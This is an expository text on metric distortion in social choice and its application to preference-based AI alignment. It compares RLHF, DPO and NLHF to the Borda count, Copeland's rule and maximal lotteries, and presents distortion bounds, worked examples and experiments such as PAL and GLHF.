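Squared distances satisfy the inequality above with κ = 3, so Plurality Veto has distortion at most 9 when harm is the square of distance. But if harm grows exponentially with distance, there is no bound. Suppose harm is e^d − 1 at distance d, the candidates are 2L apart, half of the voters are midway between them and the other half are at o. The ratio is then e^L + 2, which grows without limit as L increases.

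Every bound in the standard model applies unchanged if harm starts at 0 and rises ever more slowly with distance, as the square root of distance does. Harm measured this way still obeys the triangle inequality and produces the same ballots.

### Comparing harm between people

Adding up distances assumes that one unit of distance harms everyone equally. Many economists and philosophers doubt that we can compare people's welfare this way, and ballots contain no evidence about it. Goel and colleagues reply only that they take such comparisons for granted, though they accept that the comparisons make more sense in some settings than others. The comparisons are easier to defend when residents are choosing a library site and distance is travel time than when voters disagree about religion.

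Some guarantee survives even if voters' harms are only roughly comparable. Suppose each voter's harm is their distance multiplied by a personal sensitivity, and the most sensitive voter is ρ times as sensitive as the least. In the matching proof, the bound for voter v includes twice the distance from v's partner to o. Weighting that term by v's sensitivity instead of the partner's multiplies it by at most ρ. Plurality Veto's distortion bound therefore becomes 1 + 2ρ, which is 5 when ρ is 2 and 21 when ρ is 10.

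No deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 1 + 2ρ. In the election with two voters who disagree, the adversary can place one voter at the losing candidate and the other midway between the two candidates, and make the first voter ρ times as sensitive as the second. The loser's social cost is then 1 and the winner's is 1 + 2ρ.

### Typical elections

Unlike a worst-case result, an average depends on which electorates are assumed to be likely. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules on artificial elections from six sources: two sets of survey data, two spatial models and two standard models of random ballots. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) compares five lotteries in elections with 5, 10 or 15 candidates, using random points in 5 and 15 dimensions and a model of random ballots that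 involves no distances.

Typical results can be far from the worst case. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with a candidate at nearly every point. Copeland's rule elects the candidate in the centre, who is optimal, with an average distance of 1/4 from the voters. Random Dictatorship elects a candidate at a random point, and the average distance between two random points is 1/3. The ratios to the optimum are 1 for Copeland and 1.33 for Random Dictatorship, compared with 5 and 3 in the worst case.

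With only three candidates, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the middle candidate gets 30% of first choices and each of the others gets 35%. Plurality and instant-runoff voting both elect an outer candidate, whose average distance from voters is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the middle candidate. The ratio is 1.36, far below the factor of 5 that plurality can reach with three candidates.

*Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) gives a more general reason to expect Condorcet methods to do well. If the distribution of utilities in a population meets a certain condition, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. Large populations generated by some plausible random processes meet this condition with very high probability. The result concerns utilities rather than distances, and it gives no guarantee for populations those processes do not describe.

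Majority rule has lower distortion when the two candidates are drawn at random from the electorate, even if the adversary chooses the metric space. According to the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues, Cheng and others studied this case. The distortion is between 1.5 and 2 in general metric spaces and 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17, on a line, compared with 3 without this assumption.

Simulations also favour Condorcet methods. In 2025, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit tested 36 voting methods in a spatial model with 15 parameters. Condorcet methods and Borda gave the highest expected utility, while instant-runoff voting and plurality did significantly worse. Borda's high ranking fits Goyal and Sarmasarkar's results better than it fits the noiseless bound of 2m − 1, which is the same for Borda and plurality.

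Another way to compare rules is by how often they elect the candidate with the lowest total utility. In the two-dimensional simulations of *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026), plurality did so much more often than instant-runoff voting. When some voters ranked only some of the candidates, instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods both elected that candidate more often, at about the same rate.

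A computer can find each candidate's worst-case ratio for a given set of rankings, so voting rules can also be tested on real ballots. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* did this for the Eurovision Song Contest and the Formula One world championship, which both use positional scoring rules. The actual winner was usually the candidate with the lowest worst-case ratio, even though no scoring rule has a constant bound on its distortion.

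Charikar and colleagues defend the metric model by arguing that spatial models, despite their limitations, can be more accurate than other models of preferences. Like Cai and colleagues, they also argue that a worst-case guarantee tests a rule's robustness and need not describe real electorates. Such a guarantee covers uncertainty about where the voters are, but not errors on their ballots, and Plurality Veto's guarantee of 3 no longer holds when ballots contain errors.

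## Which voting rule does a reward model resemble?

Developers who train a language model on human judgements face much the same problem as the designer of a voting rule. People with different views compare outputs, and the developers have to combine those comparisons into a single standard for good outputs. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), the most common method, that standard is a **reward model**, a function that gives every output a numerical score. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that designers who try to stay neutral may still end up using a particular voting rule. In the simplest setting, that rule is the Borda count.

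### How the scores are fitted

An annotator sees a prompt and two outputs, and picks the better output. The usual way to explain such choices is a single Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to z depends only on the difference between their scores:

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means they pick the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

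A reward model uses the same scores for all annotators, so it treats disagreement as random error. If 70% of people firmly prefer y and 30% firmly prefer z, the fit is the same as if everyone slightly preferred y. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices.

To see how the fit settles disagreements, suppose we raise r(y) slightly. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the log-likelihood rises at the rate 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)) for each comparison that y won against some z, and falls at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) for each one that y lost. At the best fit, these effects cancel, which gives

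number of comparisons y won = sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all comparisons involving y.

The fitted model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for every output, though it may be wrong about any particular pair.

Now suppose that every pair appears equally often, and that y has a higher score than y′. The model then predicts that y is more likely than y′ to beat any third output, and more likely than not to beat y′ itself. So y has a higher predicted win rate than y′ and, by the equation above, a higher actual win rate. The scores therefore rank the outputs in the same order as the win rates. This is also the Borda order, because an output's Borda points on a ballot are the number of comparisons it would win there.

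Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link with Borda for annotators who disagree. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a separate, freely chosen score for each output. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, also in effect ranks AI models by Borda score.

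### An example with four outputs

Suppose annotators compare four outputs, w, x, y and o. A quarter of them would rank the outputs w, x, y, o, and the rest would rank them o, w, x, y. If every pair appears equally often, the results are:

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Chance under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| o against w | 75% | 50% |
| o against x | 75% | 80% |
| o against y | 75% | 95% |
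| w against x | 100% | 80% |
| w against y | 100% | 95% |
| x against y | 100% | 84% |

Outputs o and w get the same score because each wins 75% of its comparisons, even though three quarters of the annotators put o first. Output w loses heavily to o, but its unanimous wins over x and y exactly make up for that. Output x scores 1.36 less than o and w, and y scores 3.03 less.

If the first group grows from 25% to 26%, w wins 75.3% of its comparisons and o wins 74%, so w gets the highest score. If the rankings reflect distances, choosing w can be a serious mistake. Suppose the 74% who rank o first are located at o, the other three outputs share a point 2 units away, and the remaining 26% are midway between the two points. The average distance is then 1.74 to w and 0.26 to o, a ratio of 6.7. The ratio approaches 7 as the first group shrinks towards 25%, and 7 is Borda's worst case with four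 candidates.

This factor of 7 comes from combining a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues about the order of a reward model's scores with the distance-based bound for Borda that Anshelevich and colleagues proved in 2015. Neither result on its own connects reward models to distances.

The mistake persists through the next stage of training. Developers usually train the language model to produce outputs with high scores, but penalise it for moving too far from the base model they started with. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each output by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength of the training, then rescales the results to sum to 1. When w and o have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities does not change. If the base model produced w twice as often as o, the trained model will too, whatever the value of β, even though o would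 beat w by three to one in a vote.

### Training without a reward model

**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It inverts the same formula, so an output's score is 1/β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability. Developers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

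The fitting equations are therefore the same as before. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with unlimited data, DPO multiplies the probabilities of the outputs with the highest Borda win rates by the largest factors. Gölz and colleagues likewise treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent in their idealised setting.

The two methods can come apart when a model is too limited to represent the ideal solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the expected reward below that of the base model, whereas RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised it. RLHF has a weakness of its own. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), a reward model that is too simple to represent the true rewards can lead RLHF to a poor policy even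 if the language model is capable of the best one. (A **policy** is a language model seen as a set of probabilities for its possible outputs.)

How developers prepare the data can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many of them reduce each pair to a single label, the majority's choice, before fitting the scores. An output's win rate is then the share of its two-way races that it wins, so the reward model follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda. In the example, o wins all three of its races and w wins two, so o comes first. (An output that wins every race has no finite best score, but a small penalty on large scores solves this without changing the order.)

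Together with the bounds for the two voting rules, this implies, oddly, that discarding the margins lowers the worst-case distortion with m outputs from 2m − 1 to 5. In the example, the margins increase distortion because Borda adds up an output's wins against all opponents, so near-unanimous wins over poor outputs can outweigh a clear defeat by a good one.

### Why NLHF gives a maximal lottery

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced **NLHF**, in which developers fit a preference model instead of reducing the comparisons to scores. The model takes two outputs and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Developers then look for a policy that no other policy beats when each produces an output and a random annotator picks the better one.

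For one prompt and a fixed list of outputs, a policy is a lottery over the outputs. The contest between policies is then the game between Alice and Bob that defines maximal lotteries, with annotators as the voters, so its equilibrium is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* and showed that it still holds if indifferent annotators choose at random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also describes RLHF as Borda and NLHF as maximal lotteries.

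In the example with four outputs, o beats each of the others by three to one, so a maximal lottery picks o with certainty. It still picks o when the first group grows to 26% and the reward model switches to w.

Nobody can solve this game for every text that a language model might write, so in practice the model trains against opponents derived from itself. One algorithm in the 2023 paper trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. Developers also usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, so the trained policy only approximates a maximal lottery.

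Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference by asking copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population in which two out of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. For every five people, red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. The copy trained with RLHF almost always answered red, while the copy trained with a method from the NLHF family almost always answered blue, the majority's favourite. When green was removed from the options, both answered blue.

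In a third test, the preferences formed a cycle. The NLHF-type method produced each colour about a third of the time, as a maximal lottery requires. RLHF converged on green because of chance differences in training. These experiments confirm the theory in a setting built to match it, with a single prompt and three one-word outputs.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend maximal lotteries by appealing to majority rule and similar principles rather than to distances. But Charikar and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries also have metric distortion at most 3. An NLHF policy that reaches the equilibrium without a penalty is a maximal lottery, so its expected total distance from the annotators is at most 3 times the minimum for any number of outputs, as long as annotators choose by distance and make no errors. RLHF has no constant bound in the same setting.

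### Reward models that measure distance

Some reward models explicitly represent people and outputs as points in a space. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on the ideal point model, which Coombs proposed in psychology. In this model, as in the spatial theory of voting, each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. PAL fits a neural network that maps each output, together with its prompt, to a point in a space where distances match people's choices.

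Most users make too few comparisons to estimate each user's ideal point separately. PAL therefore fits a small number of shared prototype points and makes each user's ideal point a weighted average of them. For a new user, it keeps the network and the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. The main version compares squared distances to the ideal point. A second version uses the angle between the output and an ideal point that depends on the prompt.

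PAL did well when people disagreed in ways the researchers had planted:

- Simulated users each had one interest, such as art or maths, and said whether they agreed with a series of statements. With enough data, PAL's accuracy rose to nearly 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were interests.
- The researchers added colour filters to pairs of images and simulated two groups with opposite tastes in colour. In one setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, compared with 75.4% for a single shared reward function.

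On real data, extra prototypes made almost no difference. With one prototype, PAL correctly predicted 59.3% of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues suggest that the way researchers collect such data removes most of the disagreement. Labellers often follow strict instructions on what to prefer, and the Reddit summary project kept only those who agreed well enough with the researchers. In Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between images, people who labelled the same pair in the training data agreed 94% of the time.

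So the 2024 experiments show that a spatial model can recover spatial disagreement, but they do not show that real disagreement about AI outputs is spatial. Even a good fit could not show that harm equals distance, because the training data contain only choices. If harm followed the squared distances that PAL compares, Plurality Veto's distortion bound, for example, would rise from 3 to 9.

Later work has moved away from distances. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a version of PAL that scores an output by its dot product with the user's ideal point. Unless all the vectors have the same length, the ideal point is then no longer the position with the highest score. A user who likes detail would always give a more detailed answer a higher score, even if it went past the user's ideal point. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for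 Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) drops the space and fits several weighted reward functions whose votes match the annotators' vote shares. In the example with four outputs, two functions with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 would reproduce every vote share exactly.

### What the comparison with voting assumes

The theorem linking RLHF to Borda gives each output its own score, but a real reward model is a single network that has to score every output for every prompt. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models whose score is a weighted sum of an output's known features. It proves that the standard fit can rank one output above another even if every annotator prefers the second. The same weights have to fit all comparisons, so the best overall fit may contradict a unanimous preference to match other comparisons more closely.

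Borda and Copeland never rank an alternative above one that everyone prefers to it. Ge and colleagues also proved that every rule of this linear kind makes that mistake in some cases if it uses only majority results, so training on majority labels does not prevent it. Their variant of Copeland's rule respects unanimous preferences by using more information. If the mistake puts an alternative that everyone ranks below o at the top of the ranking, the distortion has no finite bound. The bounds for Borda and Copeland therefore do not automatically carry over to trained reward models.

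An election also has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can phrase one answer in many ways. Outputs x and y in the example could be slightly worse wordings of w. Without them, o would beat w by 75% to 25%. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours. If o has half the total weight and the three wordings share the other half, the weighted win rates are 63% for o and 54% for w, counting a comparison of an output with itself as a tie. But developers must decide which outputs count as close. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead deals with duplicates by assuming that each person's utility is a linear function of an output's features. Its results concern utilities, not distances.

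Even with a fixed list, the order depends on how often each output appears in the comparisons. Suppose developers draw both outputs in each pair at random, and o makes up 22% of the draws instead of 25%, while each of the others makes up 26%. Annotators then see w against weak opponents more often. Again counting each output's ties with itself, w's win rate is 70.5% and o's is 69.5%, so w gets the highest score although nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data with the same draw rates does not correct this.

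Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as outputs and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each one. With even sampling, the Borda winner was an answer that ranked second or third in each group, and a moderate change in the sampling changed the winner.

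A further assumption is that the annotators represent the system's users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers mark down answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students may not find out how to pay for college. A distortion bound applies to the total cost for the people whose preferences the rule receives, so it doesn't cover users whom the annotators don't represent. Annotators may also misreport their preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues show can move the scores in their favour.

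The bounds in this example also assume that harm equals distance and that annotators never misjudge it. If annotators make random errors that depend on distance, Borda can be much safer. The triangle inequality is harder to defend for AI outputs than for places on a map, because two people may like the same answer for different reasons. Gölz and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each output, so their bounds are not bounds on metric distortion.

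### When the whole ranking matters

A reward model ranks every output, and developers may use more than the top one, for example to show users several suggestions in order. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha, 2026) extends metric distortion to rules that return a complete ranking. Each voter has a weight for each position, and the weights never increase from top to bottom. A voter's cost for a ranking is the sum of their distances to all candidates, each multiplied by the weight of the candidate's position.

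A simple way to produce a ranking is to elect a winner, remove that candidate and repeat. If the rule knows every voter's weights, doing this with a weighted form of Plurality Veto has distortion 3, the best possible. As in a single election, the vetoes give each winner a matching, now with weighted voters. The matching implies an inequality that holds even if the optimal candidate is no longer available:

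winner's cost ≤ 2 × (cost of the optimal candidate) + (voters' total distance to their favourite remaining candidates).

Kizilkaya and colleagues apply it at every position, treating the candidate who holds that position in the best ranking as the optimal candidate. When a rule fills position j, it has removed only j − 1 candidates, so at least one of each voter's j nearest candidates remains. The weighted distances to the favourites therefore add up to no more than the cost of the best ranking, which brings the total to at most 3 times that cost. For Copeland's rule, the same approach gives an upper bound of 7, and the true value is between 5 and 7.

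The rule need not know the weights if all voters share them. Let β now stand for the distortion of the rule that picks each winner. The distortion of the whole ranking is then at most

1 + (β − 1) × (first weight − last weight)/(first weight).

Every ranking contains each candidate once, so the weight that all positions share adds the same cost to every ranking. Only the differences in weight between positions can cause a loss. With Plurality Veto and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the bound is 2.5.

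If voters have different weights and the rule has no access to them, distortion is unbounded, because one voter may care a million times as much as another. Requiring each voter's weights to sum to 1 reduces the best possible distortion to the order of m. Differing weights may be the most realistic case for a list of suggestions, since some users read only the first and others read them all.

Kizilkaya and colleagues give recommendation systems and hiring as applications. Their bounds do not cover a standard reward model, which ranks all outputs by the scores from a single fit instead of electing one winner at a time. But their measure of cost applies to any ranking, including those in the four-output example. Suppose the reward model ranks the outputs w, o, x, y when the best order is o, w, x, y. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the four places, the cost of its ranking is at most about 1.13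 times that of the best one. If only the first place matters, the ratio can approach 7. Strong RLHF training is close to this case, because it concentrates the language model's probability on the outputs with the highest scores.

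## What do the distortion bounds proved for RLHF show?

Gölz and colleagues proved distortion bounds for RLHF, DPO and NLHF. These bounds are related to metric distortion but aren't instances of it, because they use utilities between 0 and 1 instead of distances. Distortion here is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had, whereas in a metric space it means that their average distance from the chosen alternative is twice the minimum possible.

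To avoid the very weak bounds that general utilities usually lead to, Gölz and colleagues assume that choices are noisy. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own and prefers output x to output y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))),

where u is that user's utility and β is the same for everyone. (Here β measures how accurately users choose, not how strongly developers train the model.) At β = 5, a user who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time. A user who values them at 0.6 and 0.5 picks x only 62% of the time. As with noise that depends on distance, the errors reveal something about the strength of preferences.

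Many comparisons from a single user would reveal that user's utilities up to a constant. But developers may get only one comparison from each of many users, so they see a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. The main theorems assume unlimited comparisons of this kind and treat one prompt at a time.

### Two straight lines around a curve

If the logistic curve were a straight line, the share of users who prefer x to y would determine the exact difference between the average utilities of x and y. Because the curve isn't straight, Gölz and colleagues bound it with straight lines.

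Let t be u(x) − u(y), and let s be σ(β) − ½, the height of the curve above one half at t = 1.

- If t is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at 0, so σ(βt) − ½ ≤ (β/4)t.
- If t is negative, the curve lies below the line that joins its points at −1 and 0, so σ(βt) − ½ ≤ st.

The slope s is never more than β/4, so in both cases

σ(βt) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·u(x) − s·u(y).

Now average over all users. Write p(x, y) for the share who prefer x to y, and U for average utility:

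p(x, y) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·U(x) − s·U(y).

This inequality is all we need for NLHF. An NLHF policy N loses to no permitted policy, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, B. The left-hand side is therefore at least 0 when x comes from N and y from B, which gives

U(B)/U(N) ≤ (β/4)/s = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This factor, C, is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and it approaches β/2 as β grows. It doesn't depend on the number of outputs, or on any limit on how far the policy may move from a reference model, as long as N and B obey the same limit. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value for β by supposing that users pick a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6 and C about 2.34.

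### A population that looks like a tie

No method can guarantee a factor below C if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5 and there are a thousand outputs, a and 999 others:

| Users | Utility of a | Utility of each other output |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
| 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.080 |

Against any other output, the minority picks a 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair also ties, so the data are the same whichever output is a. Any method must choose some output with probability at most 1 in 1,000, and that output may be a. If it is, the average utility is about 0.080, compared with 0.199 for always choosing a, a ratio of 2.48. If the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards 0 and the minority shrinks with it to preserve the ties, the ratio approaches 2.53.

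A second comparison from each user could break the tie. If a user's two answers are independent given their utilities, a beats two different rivals 31% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses. But Gölz and colleagues proved that extra comparisons don't help any method that chooses among m outputs and gives an output that loses to every other output a probability of at most 1/m. Both RLHF and NLHF do this when no reference model restricts them.

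Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so it depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set. If every output were worth at least 0.5 to every user, even the worst choice would lose at most a factor of 2. In the worst cases for C, nearly all users get very little value from almost any output.

### RLHF without a reference model

If the policy is unconstrained, RLHF selects the Borda winner, w. Borda's distortion is unbounded for general utilities without noise, but here the straight lines give a finite bound. Let M be the average utility of an output drawn at random from the comparison data, and let o be the best output.

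1. Outputs win half of their comparisons on average, so w wins at least half. The inequality then gives M ≤ C·U(w).
2. Against the same random opponents, w wins at least as often as o. Bounding w's win rate from above and o's from below gives U(o) ≤ C·U(w) + (C − 1)·M.
3. Together, these give U(o) ≤ C²·U(w).

Gölz and colleagues also constructed populations with three outputs in which RLHF does worse than C. Their formulas give these worst-case factors:

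| β | Chance of picking a perfect output over a worthless one | NLHF | RLHF without a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25 |

For large β, the lower bound on RLHF's distortion approaches β, which is twice the factor for NLHF. The same bounds apply to DPO. If users' choices are very noisy, the method used makes little difference to the worst-case distortion.

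### How the loss becomes exponential

The gap widens dramatically when the policy must stay near a reference model, usually the base model. Here is a version of Gölz and colleagues' bad case with β = 5:

| Output | Utility for 2.5% of users | Utility for 97.5% of users | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.975 | |

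Output b does slightly better against c than a does, because the small minority almost always picks b. In a direct comparison, a beats b by 71% to 29%. But suppose a and b each make up only 0.1% of the outputs in the comparison data, and c makes up the rest. Then almost every comparison that involves a or b is against c, so the reward model gives b a higher score than a.

This does no harm if the policy can move to c, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c, and the limit on the policy's movement lets it shift freely between a and b but not make c common. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, although a's average utility is 7.8 times as high.

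At β = 10, a similar population gives a factor above 600. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's factor remains C, which is 5 at β = 10. NLHF avoids the mistake because it compares a and b directly.

But the example requires an extreme reference model. The score of b is only 0.03 higher than that of a, while the score of c is more than 3.4 higher than that of b. If training is strong enough to make b ten times as common as a, it multiplies the odds of c against b by more than 10^100. So c stays rare only if the reference model had almost no chance of producing it, even though c makes up 99.8% of the comparison data. Gölz and colleagues point out that their proof relies on this mismatch, and they leave open what happens without it.

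### The reply: a problem of mismatched data

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues took up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Nika Haghtalab worked on both this paper and the original. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. They measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model by a number B, which is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency in the data and its probability under the model.

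For a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparison data and the reference model match exactly, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The exponential loss therefore comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF itself.

The two papers agree about how users choose but differ in other assumptions:

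| | Gölz and colleagues | Oko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | As the standard fit gives them | Clipped |
| Mismatch between data and reference model | Unlimited | At most B |
| Hold on the policy | A fixed maximum distance from the reference model | A penalty, studied over several ranges of strength |
| Worst case for RLHF | Exponential in β | Order βB in a representative range, and order β without mismatch |

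The theorems don't contradict each other, because one takes the worst case over all reference models and the other shows how the worst case depends on the mismatch. The loss can grow exponentially with β while staying of order βB only if B, which is already a logarithm, grows exponentially too. The results also differ on clipping, so Oko and colleagues' upper bound does not automatically cover RLHF with unclipped scores.

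Methods that are optimal up to a constant can still differ in their worst-case factors. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for unclipped RLHF still applies when the data and the reference model match, so even then RLHF's worst-case factor is at least twice that of NLHF for large β.

The reply is more reassuring the smaller B is in practice. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. If no output is more than a thousand times as common in the data as under the reference model, B is about 7. But the ratio for a long text is the product of the ratios for its words. If one model assigns each of 500 words 1.05 times the probability that another does, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole text is about 24.

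Mismatch can also come from the prompts, which both analyses leave out because they treat one prompt at a time. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the effect of different prompts from the effect of different policies. It also studies another kind of clipping, which caps the log ratios used to compute the penalty for leaving the reference model. This can introduce a bias in the training objective that more data doesn't remove, although the bias is small if the policy rarely produces extreme ratios.

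### Chains of comparisons and AI leaderboards

The C² bound for RLHF assumes that developers draw the two outputs in each pair independently. If they favour certain pairs, RLHF's distortion has no bound for a given β, even without a reference model to restrict the policy.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of outputs. In an example with β = 5, three equal groups of users all value the first output at 0.333. The second output is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to the other two. It beats the first 50.9% of the time because two of the three groups prefer it, but its average utility is only 0.325. The third output is worth 0 to one of the groups that gained, and the other two groups value it a bit more than they did the second. It beats the second 52.3% of the time, and the average falls to 0.305. Further along the chain, the average approaches 0. If nearly all comparisons are between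 neighbours in the chain, the scores rise at every step, and the last output gets the highest score.

Gölz and colleagues apply these results to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The candidates are AI models, and a model's average utility is its usefulness to a random user with a random prompt. At β = 5, another model on the list could be 3.48 times as useful as the top-ranked one, but no more than 6.42 times as useful if the leaderboard draws its pairs independently. Gölz and colleagues noted in 2025 that the leaderboard instead showed new and highly ranked models more often, so the bound of 6.42 does not apply to it.

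The results show that a leaderboard's operators can influence the ranking by choosing which pairs of models to compare, even if every vote is honest. They don't show that an actual leaderboard has put the wrong model on top. The chain is an extreme case, and the worst populations for independent pairs require models that are nearly useless to most people, which is hardly true of the leading models.

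Gölz and colleagues ask whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would be more robust. Part of the answer follows from their inequality. Maximal lotteries keep the factor C however often each pair appears, as long as every pair appears sometimes. A Copeland winner either beats the most useful model or beats another model that does, so its factor is at most C × C = C². The Copeland bound equals the upper bound for Borda but doesn't depend on how the leaderboard chooses its pairs.

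### What does a good average mean for each group?

A policy can have a high average utility and still serve some people badly. Suppose 60% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 40% value y at 1 and x at 0. NLHF always produces x, which has the highest possible average utility, but the 40% get a utility of 0.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses the fact that a chatbot often has information about its user, for example from settings or memory, and can therefore give different people different lotteries over outputs. If groups don't overlap, developers can run NLHF on each one. But someone may be both young and an expert, and the lotteries for those two groups may conflict. Treating each combination of groups separately could require 2^K lotteries for K groups, with little data for each.

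Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. A user gets the weighted average of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to. After each comparison, GLHF shifts those groups' lotteries towards the winner and away from the loser. It also raises a group's weight if that group's lottery would have done better than the average the user got. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

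With enough comparisons, no fixed lottery beats this policy by a noticeable margin in any group. The straight-line inequality then applies within each group as it does to the whole population, so the upper bound on each group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, approaches C. The number of users GLHF needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

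Knowing the groups doesn't improve the worst case, because group membership may reveal nothing about what people want. But this knowledge helps a great deal if the members of a group agree. Define a user's shortfall as the utility of their favourite output minus the utility they get. A theorem of Brodkey and colleagues implies that, apart from sampling error, a group's average shortfall under GLHF is at most C times the smallest that any fixed lottery could achieve. Suppose β is 5, the members' favourites would give them an average utility of 0.80, and the best single lottery gives them 0.75. The smallest average shortfall is then 0.05, so GLHF's is at most 0.127. The group therefore gets an average utility of at least 0.673, and its distortion is at most 1.11 instead of 2.53.

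The same bound holds for NLHF if we treat all users as one group. It is a ratio of costs, like metric distortion, but it doesn't require distances or depend on where the zero of the utility scale is.

### Four coffees and six answers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They used the ratings of 3,369 respondents as utilities and simulated one comparison for each respondent used in training. The six overlapping groups were everyone and five others, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each lottery had to stay close enough to an even split that no coffee could get more than about 73% of the probability.

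They then measured the distortion for each group on respondents whom they had kept out of training, and took the worst group in each run. The mean results, with those of a second experiment, were:

| Method | Coffee ratings | Answers to a question |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Even split, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

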